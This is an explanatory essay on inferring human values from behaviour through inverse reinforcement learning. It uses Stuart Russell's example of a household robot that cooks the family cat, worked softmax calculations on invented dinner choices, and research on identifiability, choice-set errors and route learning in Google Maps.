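# Inferring What People Value from What They Do: Nutrition, Attachment and the Robot That Cooks the Cat

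## The robot, the cat and the idea of learning values from behaviour

People's choices are evidence of what they care about. Someone who pays extra for a flat beside a park presumably likes the park, and economists have long used such choices to estimate how much of one thing people would give up for another. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the same idea because a machine that works for people needs some account of what they want, and people are bad at giving one. Perhaps the machine can work out what they want by watching them. Researchers call this method inverse reinforcement learning. Much of the thinking behind it comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence.

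The difficulty is mostly in trade-offs. Nearly everyone values food, and nearly everyone who keeps a pet values the pet, but a machine that has learned only those two facts can't tell which matters more when the two values conflict. Russell's example is a household robot that has to make dinner, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat.

### The story and its versions

Russell gave an early version of the cat example in an April 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. He said a domestic robot would need a fair cross-section of human values, or it would do stupid things, like putting the cat in the oven because the kids were hungry and there was no food. He mentioned trade-offs, but he described the robot's fault as "missing some chunk of what's obvious to humans."

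The comparison of two kinds of value came a year later, in June 2016, when Russell wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* about a robot that cooks the cat without realising that "its sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value." By January 2017 the slides of Russell (2017) included a mock newspaper headline about a deranged robot cooking kitty for the family dinner. Russell (2017) got a laugh with it in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk filmed that April.

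The phrase "balance between nutritional value and sentimental value" comes from a talk to students at Northeastern University. Laura Castañón describes the talk in *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, which the university published on 15 October 2018. The talk took place by that date, probably only shortly before.

Others have retold the story with changes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), the owner asks for a high-protein dinner, forgets to buy meat, and comes home to find that the robot has cooked the cat. In John Thornhill's Financial Times column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the robot calculates the cat's nutritional value and serves a cat fricassee.

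Russell mostly used the story of the robot that cooks the cat as a reason for optimism. He argued in *Scientific American* and again at TED that one such incident would end the domestic robot industry, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to get values right long before machines become dangerously capable. His argument leaves open whether anyone knows how to do this.

### Why not just write the values down?

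A rule against cooking pets would solve this one case. According to Northeastern University's account, Russell objects that such rules cover only the mistakes somebody has thought of, and that nobody can foresee every solution a machine more intelligent than its makers might find.

Unforeseen mistakes also tend to be large. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. Suppose a robot's objective covers only dinner, cost and cooking time. The objective leaves out the cat's survival, so the robot will sacrifice the cat for any improvement in dinner, however slight. If the objective gave the cat's survival a modest weight, the robot would not make that trade for a slight improvement.

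Even a complete list of what people value would not show how to trade those things off against each other. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as a task where it may be hard to write down exactly how to make such trade-offs. Any driver can name speed and safety as things that matter, but hardly any could state how many seconds of delay one extra metre of distance from the car in front is worth, though they make that trade-off every time they drive. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, compared this sort of knowledge to the way English speakers "know" the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule.

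Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, judged that there is "very little chance" of specifying human objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory, though none of this amounts to a proof. An incomplete or incorrect list of objectives hardly matters for a robot vacuum cleaner. It matters more as a machine's range of action grows, because each new thing the machine can do may affect something the list left out.

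### Three principles and a cup of coffee

Russell, in *Human Compatible*, his book of 2019, proposed that designers stop putting fixed objectives into machines at all. He replaced them with three principles, which he restated in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has a single objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start it does not know for certain what people prefer.
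3. Human behaviour is the "ultimate source" of information about those preferences.

The third principle follows from the fact that a machine can't observe people's preferences directly and has to infer them from what people do. An earlier set of slides by Russell called behaviour the "best source" of information about human values. The third principle's word, "ultimate", is stronger, and it makes sense if behaviour includes speech and writing. Russell told Conn that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, but it isn't "ground truth." King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a good assistant would have treated the request as evidence and checked whether he meant to include his food and his relatives.

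In the Quanta Magazine interview, Russell used making coffee as an example of how a robot should learn values. The robot watches its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. It should conclude that having coffee is part of what this person values in the morning. The inference depends on the effort involved. The owner was sleepy and could have stayed in bed, so making coffee anyway suggests that they value it more than the time and effort it takes. A robot in another house would learn something different. Russell added that one with an English owner would learn something about the desirability of tea "in all circumstances."

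A robot that learns in this way does not have to imitate its owner. Russell himself raised the worry that it would copy bad behaviour. At TED, he imagined a listener who sneaks down at night to take things from the fridge and wouldn't want a robot doing the same. He replied that the robot should look for the motive behind the behaviour. If a passport official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, the robot can learn that he cares about the schooling and help with that.

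### Features, weights and the softmax rule

To turn the coffee story into a procedure takes a few definitions. A *feature* is a measurable property of an outcome that a person may care about, such as how much nutrition it provides, or how attached the person is to whatever the outcome destroys. A *weight* is the number saying how much one unit of a feature adds to the outcome's value or takes from it. A *reward function* is the rule that scores outcomes by what the person values, and in this literature it is usually a weighted sum of features. For the robot in the kitchen:

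$$V = w_n \times \text{nutrition} + w_s \times \text{attachment}$$

Here $w_n$ is the weight on nutrition and $w_s$ is the weight on attachment. Because attachment measures what the family would lose, $w_s$ is normally negative.

In an invented example, the cat would provide 4 units of nutrition, and the family's attachment to it is 10. If the family's weights are $w_n = 1$ for nutrition and $w_s = -2$ for attachment, cooking the cat has a value of 4 − 20 = −16, far worse than going without dinner, which scores 0. If the robot mistakenly uses −0.1 for the second weight, it gets 4 − 1 = 3 and cooks the cat. The decision changes at $w_s = -0.4$, where the two terms cancel. Multiplying both weights by ten would change no decision, so the robot only needs to get their ratio right.

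A weighted sum is a simplification because it treats the tenth unit of a feature as worth as much as the first. Russell remarked that smelling a rose is rewarding, but not a hundred times in a row. Researchers can account for this by redefining the features, but they then have more features to choose.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of them. Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, partly because humans and animals have no reward function that anyone can observe directly, according to an overview on the forum LessWrong. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and began by working out the full set of reward functions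 that would make it so.

People don't behave optimally, and a learner that assumes they do will draw absurd conclusions from a slip. If the owner once pours salt into the coffee, a strict optimiser must have wanted salt. The usual repair is the *softmax rule*, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random slips. Researchers also call it Boltzmann or noisy rationality. In the form that *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses for many kinds of human feedback, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

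$$P(\text{option}) \propto \exp(\beta \times V(\text{option}))$$

To get actual probabilities, one divides each exponential by the sum over all the options the person had.

Beta (β) measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit, the chance of picking the best one approaches 100 per cent. In between, the person is more likely to pick the better option when the gap in value is larger, so small mistakes are frequent and large ones very rare. When two options differ in value by 1, a person with β = 1 takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95 per cent. Since β multiplies the value, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, and a figure for β means little without the units of value.

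The rule turns each set of weights into a prediction that can be checked against what people do. Suppose, in the kitchen example, that β is 1 and the only options are eating the cat and going hungry. Under the family's real weights, the chance that they eat the cat is about one in nine million. Under the robot's faulty weights it is about 95 per cent, so a robot with those weights should expect nearly all families with empty fridges to eat their pets. Families don't do this, and a learner can use the mismatch to correct the weight.

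How far one observation moves the weights depends on the β the learner assumes. If β is high, the learner treats every choice as deliberate, whereas a low β leads it to attribute much of the person's behaviour to noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from the person's behaviour helps to avoid this.

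The softmax rule is still the standard assumption. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models in which people compare pairs of answers and a program infers a reward function from their preferences. Most such work uses one fixed β for all the feedback, but the paper proposes varying β according to how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

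### Three ways to end up cooking the cat

With the formula in hand, it becomes clear that the different tellings of the story describe different faults.

The robot's reward function may have no feature for attachment, and so no $w_s$ to adjust. Thornhill's robot calculates only nutrition, and the robot of the 2015 interview, with its missing chunk, sounds much the same. Such a robot behaves exactly as it would with a weight of zero, but the fix is different. Watching the family refuse to eat their pets will not help, because the learner has no feature that represents the reason. It will attribute their restraint to noise, or to some feature it does have, such as a dislike of stringy meat. Learning from behaviour does not remove this problem by itself. Abbeel and Ng's method takes the reward to be a combination of *known* features, so somebody must still list the features by hand, though not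 their weights, and that list can be incomplete.

The robot may instead have the feature but give it the wrong weight. Russell's wording from 2016 onwards describes this fault, since one value can outweigh another only if both are counted. Such a robot would sacrifice an old shoe before the cat, but it still gives the cat too little weight. More or better evidence about the family's choices could in principle correct this.

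A third robot knows the right weight but doesn't act on it. It could accurately predict that the children would cry, but its objective is to get dinner on the table, so its model of the family doesn't affect what it does. Russell similarly argued that a robot that learns how much its owner wants coffee should not come to want coffee itself. It needs a fixed objective of serving the owner's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. His first principle addresses this fault. Further estimation would not fix it, because the robot's estimate is already right.

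One way to tell the three failures apart is to ask the robot to predict how the family would react to various dinners. If the feature for attachment is missing, it will predict the same reaction to the cat as to a chicken with the same amount of meat. If the weight on attachment is wrong, it will predict some distress, but too little. If the robot ignores what it knows, it will predict the reaction correctly and still cook the cat. Critics who expect any intelligent machine to have common sense doubt that such robots would exist, and Russell would want the robot to phone the mother first, but neither point establishes how much weight attachment should get. Estimating that weight from people's choices mainly addresses the second failure. It helps only if attachment is already among the features and the robot's objective is to serve the family.

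## Fitting weights to choices, and checking that the choices contain the comparison

To estimate how much a family cares about its cat, a robot needs a record of the family's choices and a rule that connects them to weights, here the softmax rule. Fitting the weights takes only a few lines of algebra, but even when done correctly, it can't show how much the family cares about the cat if they have never made a choice that bears on it.

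### A hundred dinners

Suppose a robot has watched a family choose between stew and toast on 100 evenings, and the family picked stew 88 times. On an invented scale, stew provides 6 units of nutrition and toast 4. The robot assumes these were the only options.

Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds of picking one option over another equals β times the difference in their values. The odds of stew were 88 to 12, and the natural logarithm of that is about 2. The two dinners differ by 2 units of nutrition, and neither costs the family anything it is attached to, so:

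$$\ln\frac{88}{12} \approx 2 = \beta \times (w_n \times 2 + w_s \times 0)$$

With β set to 1, the estimated weight on nutrition, $w_n$, is about 1. The margin of error is roughly 0.3 either way with a hundred evenings of data, and would be 0.03 with ten thousand.

The weight on attachment, $w_s$, drops out because it is multiplied by zero. The likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record, is therefore the same whether $w_s$ is 0, −2 or −200, and more evenings of stew and toast won't narrow it down. A weight is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would fix it to a single value, which is true of $w_n$ in this record but not of $w_s$.

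One evening there is no stew, and the robot considers the cat. On this scale the cat has 8 units of nutrition, 4 more than toast, and the family's attachment to it is 10. The log odds of the family choosing the cat over toast are therefore $4w_n + 10w_s$. With $w_n$ at 1, the prediction depends entirely on the weight that the record left open:

| Weight on attachment | Predicted share of stew over toast | Predicted chance of cat over toast |
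|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 98% |
| −0.4 | 88% | 50% |
| −1 | 88% | about 1 in 400 |
| −2 | 88% | about 1 in 9 million |

A robot that reads missing evidence as a weight of zero is in the top row, and it cooks the cat.

That reading is easy to build in by accident. Many standard fitting methods penalise large weights to keep the estimates stable, and the penalty pulls any weight the data don't determine to zero. Other methods have other defaults. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts text generators to a user's taste by asking the user to choose between pairs of outputs. Its method starts from equal weights on every feature and keeps them if the user gives no feedback. A kitchen robot that started from weights of equal size, 1 and −1, would score the cat at 4 − 10 = −6 relative to toast and leave it alone. This robot would have seen the same dinners as the one that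 cooks the cat, and would differ only in having a better default.

### Which comparisons are in the record?

The stew and toast problem has a general form. Shen and colleagues show that two sets of weights predict identical choices whenever they agree on the difference in value between the options in every pair the person compared. One can check a record by making a table of how much the options differed, with a row for each choice and a column for each feature. If the attachment column contains only zeros, the record has no direct evidence about attachment.

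A column without zeros can also fail to determine its weight. Suppose every dinner that took one unit of attachment from the family also gave it two more units of nutrition. The robot would then learn the sum $2w_n + w_s$ precisely, but neither weight separately. To determine both weights, it needs comparisons in which nutrition and attachment change in different ratios. Repeating the same comparison doesn't help separate them.

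Researchers who train language models on human preferences face the same problem. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that if all the candidate answers to a prompt are near-duplicates, the model can't learn some of what it should "no matter how many comparisons we collect." *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that learned scores can be compared only when similar comparisons connect the items or their features. If people compare poems only with other poems, their choices don't show how a good poem ranks against good work of any other kind. Likewise, a record that compares dinners only with dinners and pets only with pets doesn't show how people rank a dinner against a pet.

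One comparison of the right kind can fill the gap. Say the family also keeps hens, each providing 7 units of nutrition, and has a mild attachment of 2 to each. On another 100 evenings the family chooses between a hen and toast, and it roasts a hen 27 times. The log odds are about −1, so $3w_n + 2w_s = -1$. Since $w_n$ is about 1, $w_s$ must be about −2. The log odds of cat over toast are then −16, with a margin of about 4 either way. Even at −12, the top of that range, the chance that the family would choose the cat is about one in 160,000.

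The robot has learned this without ever seeing anyone choose whether to eat a cat. This is the main attraction of describing outcomes by features, but it is also a risk, because the robot took a weight estimated at an attachment of 2 and applied it to an attachment of 10. Its answer is right only if the tenth unit of attachment matters as much as the second.

A learner can also measure how uncertain its estimates are. Shen and colleagues give it a spread of plausible weights instead of a single estimate, and compare the spread after the feedback with the spread before. A ratio near 1 means that the choices did little to narrow the spread. In simulations with only 10 or 25 comparisons, intervals that should have contained the true scaled weights 90 per cent of the time did so about 89 per cent of the time. But the simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the result does not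 show how accurate the intervals would be for real people.

### Does the softmax rule hold?

These calculations all assume that the softmax rule is correct, and choices between the same two dishes can't test it. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) identifies two conditions that the rule meets. Better options must always be more likely to be chosen, and the odds between two options must depend only on the gap in their values, whatever else is available. The softmax rule is the only one that meets both conditions when there are three or more options, but many other rules also meet them when there are only two.

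As a practical test, Pitis suggests holding two options fixed, adding or removing others, and checking whether the odds between the first two change. They often do when options resemble each other. Suppose the family can have stew with carrots, stew with parsnips, or toast. The softmax rule treats the stews as separate attractions and predicts that toast will fall from 12 per cent of evenings to about 6. A real family would more likely keep eating toast on 12 per cent of evenings and split the rest between the stews, at 44 per cent each. A robot that compared one stew with toast would then estimate $w_n$ at 0.65 instead of 1. Economists handle this with a nested model, in which the person first picks a group of similar options and then picks within it, but someone has to decide which options count as similar.

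### Why β and the size of the weights can't be separated

Because β multiplies the value, the stew record determines only the product of β and $w_n$. The robot got a weight of 1 by setting β to 1, but a weight of 0.5 with a β of 2 would fit the record just as well.

This hardly matters for one family's dinners, because the decision about the cat depends only on the ratio of the weights. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this kind of ambiguity representational and treats it as superficial. Shen and colleagues remove it by requiring the weights to add up to 1.

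Being unable to separate β from the weights matters more when the robot compares people. Suppose the product of β and the weight on nutrition is 1 for the mother and 3 for her son. The son may care three times as much about nutrition, or he may care as much as she does and choose more consistently. A robot that adds up the family's values to plan one dinner for everybody needs to know which is true, and their choices between stew and toast don't show it. Assuming a value for β doesn't solve the problem. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which studies it in competitive games, notes that a wrong assumption biases the scale of all the recovered rewards. And if the family chooses more carefully when a hen is at stake than when choosing between stew and toast, no single β fits both sets of choices, and even the ratio of the weights is uncertain.

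### Rewards that fit equally well

A dinner is over once the family has eaten it, but much of what people do is only a step towards something else. This adds another ambiguity about what they value, even when the learner correctly models how they choose.

Economists have worked on this since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey that field alongside inverse reinforcement learning and find that the two have arrived at much the same mathematics. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a person takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ for the total value of that action, including whatever it leads to. With β set to 1:

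$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

Behaviour therefore reveals only differences in value between actions available to the person in the same situation. It doesn't reveal how much of $Q$ is reward for the action itself and how much is expected future reward.

In another invented case, a woman comes home each afternoon and either walks to a shop for dinner or stays in. The walk has a value of −1 to her, the dinner 3, and staying in 0. With no discount for delay, walking to the shop for dinner has a total value of 2, so she does it on 88 per cent of afternoons.

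Rawat and Rust describe a trivial estimator that fits any such record perfectly. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

The estimator reproduces the woman's behaviour exactly, but only by relabelling her habits as her goals. It gives walking −0.13 and staying in −2.13, a gap of 2, which matches her choices. The fit still holds if she plans ahead. The probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the value of being in any situation is ln 1, or zero, and future situations don't affect her choice.

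It belongs to a large family of rewards that all fit equally well. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each situation, and let $p(s' \mid s,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. If γ says how much the next step counts today, then every reward of this form produces the same behaviour as the true reward $r$:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

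The added terms increase the reward for the step that brings the person to a situation and reduce the reward for the next step by the same amount, so they cancel along the way. Let $h$ be 3 at the shop and 0 elsewhere. The reward for the walk is now −1 + 3 = 2, and the reward for dinner is 3 − 3 = 0. Someone who enjoys the walk and is indifferent to dinner therefore behaves exactly like someone who dislikes the walk and wants the dinner.

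If the shop shuts for a month and the woman knows it, her log odds of walking drop to −1, and she walks on 27 per cent of afternoons. A robot that has learned the rival reward still predicts that she will walk on 88 per cent of them, because under that reward she likes the walk itself. The terms in $h$ cancelled only while walking led to dinner.

More data from the same environment will not determine the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this by counting in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only two independent numbers per situation, or 20 in total. That leaves 10 free, one value of $h$ for each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the same limit holds "regardless of how rich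 the data is."

Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose makers infer rewards from city traffic without separating what drivers want from how city traffic behaves. The car may drive well in the city but fail in the countryside. Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant." One training method produced a reward that depended on the training conditions, and the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. With a reward designed to carry over to new conditions, the ant developed a new crawling gait.

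### Three remedies and what they cost

If the learner already knows the reward of one action in each situation, it has as many equations as unknown rewards and can work out the rest. Economists call that action an anchor. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual candidates, such as doing nothing, keeping the status quo or taking an outside option, to which modellers commonly assign a reward of zero. In Peter Lee and colleagues' study of serialised fiction, which Rawat and Rust describe, the anchor is to stop reading, because a reader who quits gets nothing from the story then or later.

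A wrong anchor does not make the fit worse. Suppose the woman always buys dinner once she reaches the shop, so her behaviour there doesn't reveal how much she values it. An analyst who sets the reward for buying dinner to 3 concludes that she dislikes the walk, while one who sets it to 0 concludes that she enjoys the walk. Both match her behaviour perfectly, but only one can predict what she will do when the shop shuts.

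An analyst can restrict the form of the reward. The weighted sum of features does this by replacing a separate reward for every action in every situation with a handful of weights. An analyst could also assume that walking is never enjoyable for its own sake, which would rule out the rival reward above. Fu and colleagues' method is guaranteed to recover the true reward up to a constant, but only if the same action in the same situation always has the same outcome, and the reward depends on the situation and not on the action. Rawat and Rust doubt that economic data often satisfy those conditions. If the assumed form is wrong, for example because the sum leaves out attachment, the weights will be wrong too.

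**Observing the same person in a different environment** replaces the assumption with evidence. If the robot also observes the woman while the shop is shut, it sees her walk on 27 per cent of afternoons. The log odds of −1 give the value of the walk alone, and the difference between 2 and −1 shows that dinner is worth 3. Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, behaviour from two environments fixes the reward up to an added constant, provided the reward is the same in both and the environments differ enough in what actions lead to, or in how heavily people discount the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives further conditions for two and three environments.

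The theorem assumes that the observer knows every choice probability and the level of noise exactly. With real data, it is harder to tell whether the environments differ enough. Suppose the second environment is a month in which the woman knows that the shop will be shut on 2 per cent of afternoons. Her log odds of walking fall only from 2 to 1.94. The robot divides that gap of 0.06 by 0.02 to get the value of dinner, which is 3, so an error of 0.1 in the gap would change its answer by 5. Cao and colleagues warn that estimates become unstable in this way when the environments are too similar.

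A learner does much better when it can choose the environments in which it observes someone. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* gives an algorithm for this case. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations, so doubling the situations adds a fixed number of environments. A household robot can rarely choose this way, since it can't close shops or empty fridges to see what the family does. It would also have to be sure that the woman knows the shop is shut. If she doesn't, her walk shows what she believes about the shop and very little about what she enjoys.

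Some questions can be answered without these remedies. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward that fits. For example, the robot can predict whether the family will prefer stew to toast next Tuesday without knowing anything about $w_s$. It is therefore sensible to work out the answer to the intended question using several sets of weights that fit equally well. If the answers differ as much as they do in the table above, the record isn't enough to answer the question.

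A stronger check is to predict behaviour in an environment whose data weren't used to fit the model. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which researchers fitted a model to the control group alone and then accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. So the assumptions can be good enough in practice, at least in the cases researchers have tested.

### Route choice in Google Maps

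Choosing a road is a much easier case than choosing whether to eat a pet, because people make the relevant comparisons all the time. Travellers trade off arrival time, tolls, directness and road surface, among other things (Barnes, 2023, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*). A driver who takes a longer paved road instead of a short unpaved one accepts extra distance for a better surface. Across millions of trips, the terms of such trades vary widely, and some drivers accept them while others refuse.

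*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google's researchers fitted rewards to 110 million training trips on a network of about 200 million road segments. Their baseline was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The largest model, with 360 million parameters, raised the number of exact matches by 16 per cent for cars and by 24 per cent for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers. These are relative gains; for cars worldwide, the share of trips matched rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent.

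The structure of the problem also helps. Barnes notes that each destination creates a slightly different problem, while the rewards for the roads stay the same and arrival gets a reward of zero. In effect, the learner gets data on the same preferences in many environments, with a fixed reference point at the end of each trip.

Even so, the rewards can predict routes without describing what drivers value. The researchers trained and tested on trips from the same two weeks, over the same roads, so a reward that reflected local conditions would also have scored well. In nine test cities, the baseline matched 42.7 per cent of car trips, the best model that used only weights on road features matched 45.5 per cent, and the best model overall matched 50.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from more flexible parts of the model, including a separate adjustment for each stretch of road. That adjustment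 can capture anything that makes drivers use the road, much as the logarithm of the choice probability does. Models trained on one region also did worse in others. The researchers attribute this to local preferences, but rewards that reflected local conditions could also do worse elsewhere.

In one of the paper's own examples, Google's data marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, since the gate is almost never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which improved the suggested route. The reward makes up for an error in the map, and presumably doesn't mean that drivers like going through the gate. If someone began locking the gate, the model would keep recommending the road until it had learned from enough new trips that drivers were avoiding it.

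## Telling indifference from inattention and from missing options

A record can contain the right comparison and still give the wrong weight. Suppose a father drinks his coffee from either a plain mug or a fragile cup that belonged to his late mother, and the family's robot records his choice on 100 mornings. He uses the cup, which he might break, on 50 mornings and the mug on the other 50. The log odds are zero, so the softmax rule gives attachment a weight of zero.

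He may really not care about the cup, or he may be half asleep and never look at what he has picked up. The plain mugs may also have often been in the dishwasher. If a plain mug was clean on only 55 mornings and he took it on 50 of those, he preferred it ten to one, and the log odds are 2.3 instead of zero.

All three explanations fit the count of 50 and 50, but only indifference would make it all right for the robot to keep paintbrushes in the cup. Watching more mornings of the same kind won't show which is right, but changing something might. If someone points out which cup he is holding and he puts it back, he hadn't noticed. If he switches to plain mugs once the dishwasher has been emptied, he didn't have the option before.

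### When the robot is wrong about the options

The *choice set* is the options the robot assumes the person was choosing among. The softmax rule divides by a sum over those options, so a wrong choice set distorts the inferred preferences even if the robot observed the choice perfectly. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice a cheaper pack that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

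Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. The number shows whether the robot's list of the person's options leaves out real ones (1), includes false ones (2), or does both (3). The letter is A if the best option on the robot's list or the person's was available to the person, and B if it was only on the robot's list. There is no B1, because a list that only leaves out options can't include one the person lacked. The classes also exclude cases where the person picks something that isn't on the robot's list, since the robot could then detect the error and fall back on some safe behaviour.

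In the invented dinners below, the family likes roast best, then stew, soup, toast and porridge, in that order.

| Class | What the family could eat | What the robot assumes | Mean regret in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Stew, soup or toast | Stew or toast (it missed a tin of soup) | 0.04 |
| A2 | Stew or toast | Stew, soup or toast (the soup is out of date) | −0.04 |
| A3 | Stew, toast or porridge | Stew, soup or toast | −0.001 |
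| B2 | Stew or toast | Roast, stew or toast (the oven is broken) | 0.228 |
| B3 | Toast or porridge | Roast, stew or toast (the whole cooker is broken) | 2.059 |

The regret figures come from simulations in which a person demonstrates a route across a grid with patches of lava. Freedman and colleagues ran 24 trials for each class. Regret is the reward the robot lost by learning from the wrong choice set instead of the right one, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 2. A negative figure means the error helped.

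The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not affect the robot's performance. But the average regret for B3 was about as large as the value of reaching the goal, and its worst case was 24.7, compared with 1.2 for A3 and 1.6 for B2.

The dinners show why B3 is so much worse. Say roast has 8 units of nutrition, stew 6, toast 4 and porridge 2, and the family eats toast when the only other option is porridge. That choice favours a nutrition weight of 1 over a weight of −1 by about 7 to 1. But the robot's list leaves out porridge and includes roast and stew, which the family couldn't have. On that list, the same choice favours −1 by about 55 to 1, so the robot concludes that the family prefers less nutritious food, the opposite of the truth.

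The same kind of error could make a robot underestimate attachment. A family might kill a pet hen when floods have cut off the shops. If the robot assumes the family could have reached the shops, it will conclude that the hen hardly mattered to them.

Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors in A1 and A2 cancel out, giving an expected regret of zero, if the person would choose the same thing from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely to occur the other way round. The average harm from overlooking a tin of soup then equals the average benefit from imagining one. Real errors are unlikely to balance this way. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that they had also rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. That one extra option produced a regret of 0.666.

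Researchers disagree about which way a robot should err. Freedman and colleagues suggest a long list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less so. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a short one. In their example, someone steering a robot arm with a joystick can't help spilling most of a cup of coffee. If the robot assumes that the person could have kept the cup level, it will conclude that they wanted to spill. If it compares the attempt only with similar or clumsier movements, it can work out that they were trying to keep the cup upright.

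Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when a person always picks the best available option, a robot that lists too many options for that person can become certain of the wrong reward, whereas a robot that lists too few at worst learns nothing. They had 10 students teach a robot arm three tasks that the controls made hard to demonstrate properly. Their method, which used a short list, estimated the intended weights more accurately than one that assumed the students could demonstrate anything.

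The proof doesn't carry over to the softmax rule, under which a short list can also make a robot overconfident. If a family picks stew over toast, it seems to value nutrition. But if it also turned down a pie with 8 units of nutrition, that evidence cancels out, because the stew is halfway between the toast and the pie. A robot that left the pie off its list would be too sure that the family values nutrition. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, lists that were too short tended to make the robot overconfident.

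The two groups are right to worry about different errors. It is dangerous to leave out options the family really rejected, or to add ones it could never have had. A household robot doesn't always have to guess, though, because it can look in the cupboard or ask whether the oven works.

### When people overlook a feature

The shopper who missed the cheap peanuts in effect had one fewer option. The sleepy father has both cups in front of him, but he chooses without considering their sentimental value. To describe his choice, the learner needs a model in which people can attend to some features and neglect others.

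*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes farther away. The robot later keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop. The demonstrations alone don't show whether the person was indifferent to the distance or had too much else to think about.

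The standard softmax rule has one β for the whole choice. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

$$P(\text{demonstration}) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i \, w_i \, \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the total amount of feature $i$ in the demonstration, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\beta_i$ measures how consistently the person attended to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the weight drops out, as attachment did in the record of stew and toast, so any value of $w_i$ fits equally well. If $\beta_i$ is small but not zero, very different weights predict nearly the same behaviour.

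This is worse than the ambiguity from a single β, where the choices still determine the ratio of the weights. With a separate β for each feature, the choices determine only the products $\beta_i w_i$, so the ratio is unknown too. If the family's β is 1 for nutrition but 0.05 for attachment, its real weight of −2 on attachment will look like −0.1, the figure that led the robot to cook the cat.

The same problem affects comparisons of chatbot replies. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those where the difference is hidden. Both can produce an even split in choices, and the standard model treats both as a small difference in value. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, since many combinations of values, attention and habit fit them equally well. Even if the learner knew how attentive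 people were, it would need roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to tell which option was better if attention fell to a tenth.

Uneven attention can reverse the ranking a model infers. In one of Xing's examples, recast with dinners, pie is worth 2 to a family, stew 1 and toast 0. The family picks pie over stew 60 per cent of the time, pie over toast 60 per cent, and stew over toast 88 per cent, because it attends closely only to the last pair. It picks the better dinner more often than not in every pair, yet a softmax model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks stew above pie.

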